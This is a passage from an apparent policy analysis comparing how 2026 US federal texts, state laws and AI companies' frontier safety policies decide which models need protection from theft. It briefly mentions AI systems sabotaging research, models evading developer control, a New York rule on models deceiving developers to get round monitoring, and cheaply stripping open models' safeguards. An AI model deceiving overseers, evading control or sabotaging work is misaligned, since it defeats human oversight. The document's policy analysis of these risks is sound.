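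If these accounts are right, the framework requires both tests to be met. National security risk is a form of the absolute test, and the state-of-the-art condition is a rough version of the relative test. The order had required only the first, so adding the second narrows the list. Axios' sources expected the list to leave out many companies with less advanced systems.

The second condition is rough because it leaves out what the thief already has. Suppose the hazard threshold is 70, the rival's best model scores 80, and an American company has an older closed model at 90 and a new one at 100.

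| Model or event | Dangerous? | Would a theft give the rival an edge? | State of the art? | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The new model, at 100 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The older model, at 90 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The new model, after the rival reaches 100 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The older model meets both of the original tests but still isn't covered. The new one stays covered even when stealing it would no longer help the rival. Because "state of the art" is undefined, officials could avoid the first error by reading the term broadly, but they could also read it narrowly.

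During the 30-day review, the model would be in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and the company would limit which employees could use it. These measures would help protect against theft, but they would start late, because officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. A state could steal the model in the months before the review, when the theft would also give it the longest lead.

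### What leaving out open models implies

The framework excludes open-weight models, and Axios reported an explicit statement that nothing in it restricts them after release. The exclusion is reasonable for preventing theft, since nobody needs to steal a file that anyone can download. But it is hard to defend given the framework's other purpose, finding dangerous models before release. If a closed model were good at hacking, the government would review it before the developer sold access. If the developer published the weights instead, the framework would not cover the model, even though anyone could then use it for hacking.

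The exclusion is also a problem for the relative test. An American open model better than anything China had would give the Chinese state the whole of *C* − *B* without any effort, and the framework would not require anyone to assess how large that gain was.

A voluntary agreement with American companies could never have covered Chinese open models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* quotes Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist, as saying it "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". The administration had considered other measures against Chinese models, such as placing their developers on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that face special licence requirements. It had also considered making American companies that host Chinese models liable for security breaches.

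Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former Biden adviser, told Axios that the exclusion might give Chinese open-source companies a "boost". Nolan found that some smaller American developers instead feared that customers might prefer closed models that seemed to have government approval over open ones. Both effects are possible, but neither has much to do with whether a stolen model would be dangerous.

### Why officials object to distillation

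Much of what American officials wrote about stolen AI in 2026 concerned distillation. On April 23 Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, issued memorandum NSTM-4. He accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "exploiting American expertise and innovation" (as quoted in ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*). Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports his warning that distillation lets these entities release models that seem to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, which is a concern about relative advantage.

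Kratsios also warned about lost safeguards, but the ones he described keep a model's answers "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking". A politically biased model may be a bad product or useful for propaganda, but it is not hazardous in the same sense as one that will help anyone build a weapon. His warning is therefore much weaker evidence than it first appears that he was using the absolute test.

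In their September warning, the NSA, CISA and the FBI also relied mainly on lost lead. AFCEA's *CISA Warns AI Companies of Malicious Knowledge Distillation Campaigns* reports that CISA complained that Chinese companies were acquiring restricted capabilities in less time and at lower cost, which in this report's terms means that distillation shortens the lead time, *L*. In a passage that CyberScoop quotes, the agencies called extraction the core of the companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement" to it.

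The agencies' practical advice does not depend on how dangerous a capability is. They told developers to look for signs such as new accounts that immediately reach their usage limits and groups of accounts that behave alike. SecureWorld reports that they also recommended quietly giving suspected distillers worse answers. A company following this advice would treat someone copying customer-service skills much like someone copying hacking skills. Under an absolute test, it would deal with the person copying hacking skills first. The Next Web points out that ordinary customers wrongly suspected of distillation would get worse answers with no explanation. That harm is easier to justify when the company is protecting dangerous abilities than when it is protecting customer-service skills.

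Two House committees gave a wider range of reasons in November. Their Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, had investigated American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models and announced the results in the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). The House Homeland Security Committee published the report itself, which lists four main grounds for concern.

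- **Lost lead.** The chairmen wrote that Beijing was "using stolen intelligence to close the gap", and that it was no longer safe to assume Chinese models were six months behind in cybersecurity.
- **Missing safeguards.** Anyone can strip the safeguards from Z.ai's newest open model for a few thousand dollars of computing power. The chairmen also cited breaches at South Korean banks, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.
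- **Military use.** An annex deals with Z.ai and the Chinese military's Cyberspace Force.
- **Dependence.** American companies might come to rely on Chinese models and find them hard to replace. The chairmen compared this to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove.

The first ground fits the relative test and the second fits the absolute test. Military use can fit either, since an army might gain a general advantage or a particular dangerous weapon. In an earlier investigation, announced in *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling* (2026), the House Select Committee on China leaned towards general advantage. It treated AI leadership as a national security priority and described military strength as one of Beijing's aims.

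Neither test covers dependence on Chinese models, because dependence concerns what Americans use and would be a worry even if China had copied nothing. The companies in the investigation used Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*), none of which is hazardous in itself.

The South Korean breaches are the best evidence here for the absolute test, because the harm came from what the attacker could do with the model, regardless of which country was ahead. But the same reasoning applies to any capable open model. The committees find that the United States lacks a competitive open-weight model, and their first set of recommendations is to build one. If an American company published a model as good at hacking as Z.ai's, criminals could strip its safeguards just as cheaply. Building an American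 model makes sense for reducing dependence and competing with China, but it would not address the second ground unless that model were safer.

### A bill against model theft

The main bill on this subject is H.R. 8283, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Bill Huizenga, a Republican, introduced it on April 15 with Moolenaar. The bill would require the government to identify foreign entities that carry out "model extraction attacks" on American closed models, or that sell access to fraudulent accounts. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, says it would create a public list of attackers and make them eligible for the Entity List and sanctions.

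As introduced, the bill uses neither test. It defines a closed-source model by who controls the weights and how customers get access, with no minimum capability. A foreign company that secretly distilled a weak chatbot would be an attacker in the same sense as one that distilled Mythos 5. The company would still be an attacker if it already had a better model. Its status depends on whether the model's owner is American, the attacker is foreign, and the attacker broke the terms of use or got around access controls. The attacker does not have to come from a rival state, because any foreign person who carries out such an attack becomes an "entity of concern".

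This resembles a law against theft of property, which applies whether the stolen item is dangerous or merely expensive. It is simple to enforce because nobody has to measure *C*, *H* or *B*. The assessment would have to cover the economic and security consequences of successful attacks, so officials could use the two tests there, but the bill's definition of an attack does not depend on them.

The arguments for the bill rely more on relative advantage than its definitions do. The bill's statement of purpose calls extraction a "short cut" to advanced capabilities. FDD Action adds that distillation lets China get around chip controls, because a company can copy an American model's abilities instead of training its own from scratch. This may be true of the largest Chinese developers, but the bill's definitions would also cover attacks that don't narrow any capability gap.

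Despite its title, the bill may not cover the theft that matters most, which is copying a model's weights. Its opening section includes weights among the things an attacker might acquire, but its definition of an attack refers to "such querying" and to extracting capabilities to build or improve *another* model. A spy who copied the weights from a server and ran them would not have queried the model or built another one. Other laws cover break-ins, and a court might read the definition broadly. Still, Toner warned senators that too narrow a focus on distillation could distract from other threats, and called weights the type of intellectual property that frontier companies most need to protect.

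The threat of listing might also have little effect on companies already on the list. Z.ai has been on the Entity List, and the September advisory accuses it of distilling American models up to mid-2026. Blocking sanctions could do more because they restrict a company's finances as well as its purchases of American technology.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 43 to 0 on April 22 to approve an amended version of the bill. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimated in May that implementing it would cost about $35 million through 2031. The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, a bill-tracking page, lists votes by the full House and Senate as pending.

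### Bills on dangerous models

Three broader proposals, the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, would regulate frontier AI whether or not anyone steals it. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares them. Nolan describes the FRONTIER Act as a bipartisan bill for civilian-led oversight. Its co-sponsor Lori Trahan argued that AI governance belongs in an agency "where it can be seen and questioned", in contrast to the unpublished August framework. None of the three proposals was law as of December 4, and the SAFE AI Act was still a discussion draft.

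| Proposal | Main feature |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Government evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside AI companies, and liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties |

All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. As a general power, this is an absolute test, since a model could be too dangerous to release even if China had its equal. How absolute it would be in practice depends on how the regulator judged danger. If the regulator counted only the risk a model added beyond that of models already available, it would be using marginal risk, and the baseline would change as the available models changed.

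Blocking a model's release does not protect its weights, and can make them more attractive to steal, because a thief could have the model for longer before the public does. A regulator that blocks a release because the model is dangerous therefore has a strong reason to ask how well the developer is guarding it.

The SAFE AI Act would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Such a limit could reduce danger, but if it applied only to American companies, it would also shrink their lead over China. Supporters of the limit would have to accept that trade, so they could not also be committed to the largest possible lead.

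### The texts compared

In the table, "test used" means the test in each document's operative words. For the memoranda and the Action Plan, it covers only the passages about protecting models.

| Text | Operative trigger | Test used | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's memorandum, October 2024 (rescinded) | American AI intellectual property at risk from foreign intelligence | Relative, with no minimum | Keep a lead in foundational capabilities |
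| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | No specific trigger | Closest to relative | Global leadership in AI |
| H.R. 8283, April 2026 (as introduced) | A foreign entity extracts capabilities from an American closed model without permission | Neither | Stop adversaries from threatening national security by copying American models |
| Executive order, June 2, 2026 | Cyber ability above a classified threshold | Absolute, for hacking only | Innovation, security and protection from theft |
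| NSPM-11, June 2026 | "Most cutting-edge" American AI | Roughly relative | A decisive and enduring advantage |
| Voluntary framework, August 2026 | A closed model that is state of the art and a national security risk | Both, joined by "and" | Government review before release |
| NSA, CISA and FBI advisory, September 2026 | Signs of large-scale distillation | Relative in its reasons, neither in its advice | Stop Chinese companies from taking restricted capabilities |
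| House committees' report, November 2026 | None, since it only makes recommendations | Both, plus dependence | Reduce the risks of relying on Chinese models |
| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals | A model dangerous enough to block | Absolute | Federal oversight of frontier AI |

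## Which test do AI companies' security policies use?

Federal texts leave most decisions about guarding weights to developers. Many developers have published frontier safety policies, which set capability thresholds and describe the precautions they will take when a model reaches one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* traces the idea to METR's own work in 2023 and lists twelve companies with such a policy. Nearly all the thresholds in the leading companies' policies use the absolute hazard test. Companies mostly make comparisons with competitors later, when they decide how much to protect a model that has crossed a threshold.

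### Google DeepMind: a security level for each danger

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) gives the most explicit reasons. It matches each threshold to one of RAND's security levels and adds a level called 2+, which is RAND's level 2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers.

| What the model can do | Level | Reason to protect it | Reason not to go higher |
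|---|---|---|---|
| Help actors with low or medium resources cause severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 2+ | Defences against some of these weapons are hard to build | The actors who would gain most are unlikely to be skilled thieves |
| Help enough with major cyberattacks to cause severe harm | 2+ | Well-resourced states might want the model | Automated defence and social adaptation could limit the harm, and more security would slow innovation |
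| Systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings | 2+ | The harm could be severe | The harm would come more slowly, and society could defend itself |
| Substantially accelerate AI progress (and it has already done so) | 3 | A thief could move on faster to more powerful models | The acceleration comes partly from surrounding systems, which the weights do not include |
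| Fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | 4 | A thief with enough computing power could soon reach far greater capabilities | None, provided that the whole field adopts the same level |

The first three thresholds are absolute. Google DeepMind measures the added harm against "a baseline without generative AI", so a model stays above a threshold even when a rival builds an equally capable model.

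The row on cyberattacks shows how much the choice of test affects security. Google DeepMind accepts that states might want such a model, yet recommends level 2+, which would not stop their best hackers. Under the relative test, rival states are the most important thieves to stop, so level 2+ would be far too low for any model that gave one of them a real advantage.

The reasoning about weapons has a weakness even under the absolute test, because it assumes that the people who would misuse a stolen model are the ones who would steal it. A skilled criminal group could sell a copy to people who could not have stolen the model themselves, and a state that stole the model could lose its copy to such people.

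### Anthropic: one plan for itself and another for the industry

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit" to unilaterally following the industry-wide recommendations. Three of the policy's four thresholds bear directly on theft, and the fourth concerns sabotage by AI systems.

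| What the model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep its existing protections, called ASL-3, or better ones | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Replace the scarce experts needed to create new weapons of this kind | Apply protections at least as strong to more uses of the model | Security roughly at RAND's level 4 |
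| Automate AI research or dramatically speed it up | Research into unusually strong security, with close monitoring of AI development | Security roughly at level 4, against attackers who may include the most capable states |

In May 2026, Anthropic rewrote its threshold for new weapons to match more closely the threat it had in mind. To meet it, a model must now let a well-resourced team do work that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. Anthropic measures this against a world with only the AI models of 2023, so the baseline again stays fixed.

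The blog analysis *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that the policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, meaning it does not define how good at hacking a model must be before its weights need more security. This gap is surprising in a policy based on hazard, since hacking ability was one of Anthropic's main reasons for restricting Claude Mythos Preview. The company has nevertheless protected its best hacking models in practice.

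### OpenAI and Meta: what counts as a new harm

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High threshold, which calls for safeguards before release, and a Critical threshold, which calls for them during development as well. A model can therefore need protection even if OpenAI never releases it, which matters because a thief may want it most before release. In May 2026, OpenAI wrote in a separate document on its legal duties that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach (OpenAI, 2026).

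OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. To judge novelty, OpenAI compares the harm with what people could already do using existing tools without frontier AI. If a Chinese company had already published a model that could help build a weapon, the harm would still count as new. The novelty criterion therefore works like the baselines in uplift studies and does not measure a rival's position.

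Like Anthropic, OpenAI acts when it cannot show that a model is safe. It had not established that Astra, a model it had not yet released, was above the Critical threshold for cyber ability, but on August 7, 2026, it announced that it could not rule this out. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) attributes this conclusion to internal evaluations and expert assessments from the preceding days.

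Meta's original framework, from February 2025, built a comparison into its threshold. Its most serious category covered models that would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic attack. Meta planned to stop developing such a model and restrict access to a small group of experts, with protections against theft. Read literally, "uniquely" would exclude a model if another model could provide the same help. That makes Meta's threshold closer to a test of marginal risk than the other companies' thresholds.

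### Anthropic's move to ASL-3 in May 2025

ASL stands for AI Safety Level. Anthropic first used the levels to classify models, but since October 2024 the levels have referred to groups of safeguards. ASL-3 has a deployment standard, which covers misuse by customers, and a security standard, which covers theft of the weights.

The decision to adopt ASL-3 depended on the burden of proof in Anthropic's policy at the time. Anthropic could deploy or store a model with the weaker ASL-2 safeguards only if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Otherwise the model needed ASL-3, and Anthropic would reassess it during the upgrade to confirm that it did not need safeguards stronger than ASL-3.

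When Anthropic was preparing to release Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its tests did not establish that the model had crossed the threshold for helping people with basic technical training make weapons. But the tests could not rule this out, whereas they had for every earlier model. In one trial, people planning how to acquire a biological weapon scored about two and a half times as high with Opus 4 as with the internet alone. Anthropic applied ASL-3 as a precaution. It compared people with and without the model, and its decision did not depend on whether China had a similar one.

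Anthropic had narrowed the security standard that same month. Until then, the standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working for a foreign government with great skill. On May 14 Anthropic excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. It gave two reasons:

- The weapons danger it had in mind involved many people using an unguarded model. Anthropic thought this was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, than from theft. Few employees could steal the weights, so excluding them did not change the risk much.
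- The danger from automated AI research came mainly from AI systems sabotaging work inside the company, which does not require anyone to steal weights.

The first reason is only partly convincing. Few people could steal a model's weights, and theft may be less likely than a jailbreak, but one employee who posted the weights online would permanently give everyone a copy without safeguards.

The exclusions would make little sense under the relative test, because using an employee to steal a model is one of the most plausible ways for a rival's intelligence service to gain its country an edge. The exclusions are easier to defend under an absolute test aimed at novices, because a state with its own weapons scientists gains little from help that a novice would need.

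### What became of ASL-3

ASL-3's deployment safeguards had a serious gap from the beginning. From May 2025 until April 2026, contractors who rated Claude's answers used it without the filters that block biological weapons requests. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, this affected about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. The setting that disabled the filters also stopped the system from recording what they would have caught. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of concerning misuse. But it had justified its narrower security standard partly by arguing that the main danger was misuse of the running model, so the failure was in the safeguards that argument depended on most.

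In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the first version committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic dropped that unilateral commitment. It also stopped defining future levels by lists of required controls, which it had found too rigid. Under the new policy, a developer should instead make a strong argument that its precautions are enough against particular attackers. ASL-3 remains as a minimum for models that might help with chemical or biological weapons.

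The security half of ASL-3 now includes limits on how fast data can leave Anthropic's systems, two-person approval for access to weights, and a rule that only approved software may run. The same blog analysis reports that these controls target criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. They still do not cover sophisticated insiders or the most skilled state hackers, whom Anthropic said no frontier developer could yet stop.

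Anthropic also expects the problem to get worse. Its reasons include its use of more data centres and the closing of other routes to its models. Stricter customer checks and defences against distillation make it harder to copy a model's abilities through ordinary access, which makes stealing the weights more attractive. A company could therefore be right to strengthen its security because theft had become more likely, even if its models' hazard had not changed.

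### Automated AI research and the balance of power

The thresholds for AI research come closest to the relative test. Anthropic explains its threshold by citing the danger of "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power" and threats to international security. It says very fast progress in energy, robotics, weapons development or AI could have these effects.

A model reaches this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company also counts the threshold as met if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly in large part because of automated research, and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

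Doubling the speed means making two years' normal progress in one year. Suppose that in a normal year a developer uses 3 times as much computing power and makes its methods 3 times as efficient. Together they multiply its effective computing power by 9. Two normal years would multiply it by

9 × 9 = 81,

so the developer would need an 81-fold increase in a single year to meet the threshold. Making each researcher twice as productive might produce much less, since research also depends on computing power and on the time experiments take.

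Anthropic's threshold uses an absolute measurement, although the reason for the threshold is partly relative. Anthropic compares its progress with its own past progress and with what it would have expected without much help from AI, not with China's progress. Its model would therefore still be above the threshold if a Chinese company reached the same speed.

The recommended security also depends on who the thief is. Anthropic says developers should defend against the strongest plausible attackers who are not bound by a credible safety regime. Those who are bound by one "would not need to be treated as threats to each other's model weights." If China joined a trustworthy international agreement on AI safety, Anthropic's recommendation would no longer require protection against Chinese spies. A government applying the relative test to protect its lead would still want that protection, because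 a rival can handle a stolen model safely and gain an advantage from it.

Google DeepMind explains its research thresholds by saying that a stolen model might help the thief build "yet more powerful models". This corresponds to an increase in *g*, the thief's rate of progress. A state with many chips would gain more than a criminal group with few, so how dangerous the theft is depends on the thief. But Google DeepMind is mainly concerned that society would have less time to adapt to powerful AI, which would still apply if the thief came from a friendly country.

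### A threshold met on a forecast

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met the research threshold. The company based this decision on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, according to the filing quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). It did not think its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

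Earlier, in August, Anthropic had reported an acceleration of less than a factor of 2. METR, which saw the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's own figures and thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July 15. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

Using a forecast is sensible for security because a state could steal a model from the company's servers months before published results show that the model has accelerated AI progress. But outsiders have trouble checking a forecast, and Zinner notes that the filing did not identify the future models or give their expected speed.

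Anthropic recommends that the industry reach level 4 at this threshold, but does not commit to doing so itself. Its own plan requires comprehensive logs, AI systems that search them for threats, and research into stronger security. In December the Financial Times reported assessments that put Anthropic at or below level 3. The company therefore seems to have passed a point at which it thinks frontier developers should have much better protection than it has.

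### The six-week delay

Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to a passage by Amodei quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). The delay was mainly to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. Amodei said that no incident had prompted it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI companies need to slow down enough to develop the technology safely.

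Amodei measured the downside of delay relative to competitors. He wrote that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He also opposed a complete halt, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He treated the danger of the next model as a reason to delay, and rivals' progress as a limit on how long the delay could be.

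However, a delay can also protect a lead. Suppose that Anthropic's next model would be *L* weeks ahead of China's best, that stealing it would eliminate the whole lead, and that the delay costs exactly six weeks of it. Ignoring the small overlap between the two losses, the delay preserves more of the lead than it costs if it lowers the chance of theft by more than

6 / *L*.

| Lead over China | Reduction in the chance of theft needed |
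|---|---|
| 26 weeks (six months) | 23 percentage points |
| 52 weeks (a year) | 12 percentage points |

Six weeks of security work might not reduce the chance of theft by 23 percentage points against a leading state. But the delay could still be worthwhile. This calculation leaves out the benefits of better alignment and of keeping a dangerous model from spreading, and some of the security improvements would also protect later models.

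### Clauses about competitors

The three companies whose current frameworks are discussed here all take into account what other developers do, but none of the clauses below directly compares a stolen model with what a particular rival state has.

| Clause | What the company compares | What may follow |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, competitor's release | Its safeguards with those on another developer's high-risk system | It may adjust its own requirements |
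| Google DeepMind, similar models | Its model's abilities with those of public models that have weaker security | It may lower the recommended security level |
| Google DeepMind, matching security | Its security with that of others who have similar models | It may accept less than the recommended level |
| Anthropic, in the lead | Its progress towards a model that automates research with its competitors' progress | It will delay until it can make a strong safety argument or loses a significant lead |
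| Anthropic, careful competitors | Its overall precautions with theirs | It will match or exceed them, and delay if necessary |
| Anthropic, marginal risk | The risk from its models with the unavoidable risk from others | It may continue, with extra explanation and approval |

OpenAI's clause attracted the most attention when it appeared in April 2025. *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* described it as a response to growing competitive pressure. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) required the company to first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The company would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

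The clause makes more sense for safeguards on a running model than for security. If another company offers a chatbot without safeguards, people who want dangerous help can use it instead. But a thief who wants weights gains nothing from another company's chatbot unless its weights are easier to obtain.

Google DeepMind's clause on similar models addresses this by referring to public models with weaker *security*. The clearest case is an open-weight model, whose weights need no theft at all. A poorly guarded closed model could have a similar effect, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a state will try to steal equally good models from two companies and needs only one of them. If its chances of success are *p* and *q*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it gets at least one model is

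1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*).

| Security at the two companies | Chance of theft at each | Chance the state gets a model |
|---|---|---|
| Both weak | 40% and 60% | 76% |
| Only the first improves | 5% and 60% | 62% |
| Both improve | 5% and 5% | 10% |

The first company reduces its own chance of a theft by 35 percentage points but reduces the state's chance of getting a model by only 14. This supports Google DeepMind's view that its recommendations have limited value unless the whole field follows them. It is also a reason for common rules, since the two companies can reduce the state's chance far more together than either can alone.

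The clause on matching security is harder to defend. It lets Google DeepMind judge its protection adequate if it equals what others give to similar models, even when all those models are easy to steal. Two companies with weak security could each cite the other as justification. This is the ratchet objection to marginal risk, applied to falling security standards instead of rising capability.

Anthropic's clause about being in the lead is strictest when a theft would probably help a competitor most, but the company gives a different reason for it. It fears that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace, so it promises to delay only when it is far enough ahead to do so. The promise also requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model, which would be hard to find when American companies are only months apart. Anthropic says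 it would strongly consider pausing in other situations but does not promise to.

The marginal risk clause in Anthropic's policy at least requires the company to say when it considers a model's risk significant in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from other developers' models. When marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to continue, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, must both approve the risk report.

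### Why companies prefer hazard thresholds

A company can test whether its own model helps with weapons or hacking, but it usually has no intelligence service to tell it what an unreleased Chinese model can do. Google DeepMind can judge whether a model has reached its research thresholds partly from records of how much its own work has sped up.

Fixed thresholds also give a company a deadline. Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop these policies in 2023, explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that one aim was to make developers work urgently on precautions. If a company says it is unsafe to train a model with some ability until certain protections are ready, its staff know what to build and roughly when they will need it. A threshold based on China's progress would move whenever that progress changed, and staff might not find out in time.

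Cost may be another reason. Thresholds based on whether a model helps novices call for protection against criminals, which is much cheaper than protection against leading states. Google DeepMind openly weighs the "costs to innovation" when it sets its levels. That is reasonable, but a company that bears those costs and chooses its own thresholds has an incentive to choose ones it can afford to meet. The paper *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises the framework for relying on internal judgment with limited outside accountability.

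### Valuable models below the thresholds

The main objection to these policies is that they may give too little protection to models that are useful to a rival state but not dangerous in themselves, like the hypothetical chip-design model. Under Google DeepMind's framework, a model below every threshold poses an acceptable risk and needs no particular security level.

Anthropic's research threshold could cover some of these models, since it mentions energy, robotics and weapons development. But for now the company tests only for acceleration of AI research. It says this is easier to assess, that AI systems are probably strongest there, and that faster AI research could soon produce all the other dangers. These are good reasons to begin with AI research, but testing only for that would miss a model that transforms weapons manufacturing while contributing little to AI.

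The companies can reply that these policies are only part of their security. Google DeepMind writes that other considerations may lead it to protect models more strictly, and that its actual security may often exceed the recommended levels. Anthropic likewise says its policy focuses on catastrophic risk, and does not treat it as a complete account of what it protects.

Developers also have commercial reasons to guard a valuable model, but those reasons are weakest against the thief that matters most under the relative test. A competitor that stole the chip-design model and sold access to it would take the developer's customers, but an intelligence service that used it secretly in its own country's weapons factories might never reduce the developer's sales.

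## Which test do California, New York, the European Union and China use?

California and New York have passed laws requiring the largest developers to have safety policies like these. The European Union has a binding AI law and a voluntary code that explains how to comply with it, and China has proposed export controls on its own AI technology. All four use training compute to help decide which developers or models to cover, but they care about model theft for different reasons.

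### California: size decides who, danger decides what

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025. It applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes that later fine-tuning counts towards the total. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

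These limits are a poor guide to danger, because a start-up with little revenue could train a model that is just as useful to a terrorist. The California Legislature warned in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025) that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may need further legislation.

What developers have to guard against is "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve at least one of the following:

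- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight
- a model evading the control of its developer or user

This is an absolute hazard test, and its figures are the same ones Anthropic uses for regulatory purposes. The definition covers storing a model as well as using it, so a model that has never left its developer's servers can already pose a catastrophic risk.

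According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, information from a model does not count towards catastrophic risk if people can get it in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. Instructions that also appear in a textbook are therefore excluded, but instructions still count if the only other source is a free Chinese model. The baseline is a world without foundation models, so it doesn't rise each time someone publishes a more capable one.

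### What SB 53 requires on weights

California requires large developers to write, follow and publish a safety framework. The framework must describe, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer "by internal or external parties" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). A closed model's weights remain unreleased even when customers use it online, so the duty should continue after launch.

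SB 53 does not set a security level. A developer could describe defences that would stop criminals but not a leading state, and comply as long as it followed its own description. Because the law mentions internal parties, the developer must address insiders, whom Anthropic's ASL-3 standard partly excludes, but it does not have to be able to stop the most sophisticated ones.

The law is less demanding after a theft. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death. The relevant category, as quoted in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), covers the exfiltration of weights that "results in death, bodily injury". If a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model and used it to design chips, and nobody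 was hurt, the developer would not have to report the theft under this category, however much the other country gained.

That makes sense for a law that ignores relative advantage, but it is weak even as a test of absolute hazard. If the stolen model could help someone make a pathogen, the best time to warn the authorities would be before anyone used it. The developer might also never learn that a particular injury involved its stolen weights.

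Legislators could have avoided this problem, as they did for deceptive models. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* describes New York's version of that rule, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The rule excludes deception during tests designed to provoke it, and it applies even if nobody has been hurt. A similar rule for theft would require a report as soon as a developer learned that someone had copied a dangerous model.

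### How New York moved towards California

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025 and an amended version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's summary. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The amendment brought its main definitions into line with California's.

| | New York, December 2025 | New York, as amended | California |
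|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the heaviest duties | Developers that spend over $100 million on compute | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Compute threshold for a model | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Harm to people | 100 or more deaths or serious injuries | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries |
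| Damage | $1 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |

The first change tied the law less closely to the hazard, because spending on compute gives some indication of how capable a developer's models are, while revenue depends on how well it sells them. A company that spends $200 million on compute and earns $100 million would have met the original condition but not the amended one. The lower casualty figure has the opposite effect, since it brings smaller disasters within the definition.

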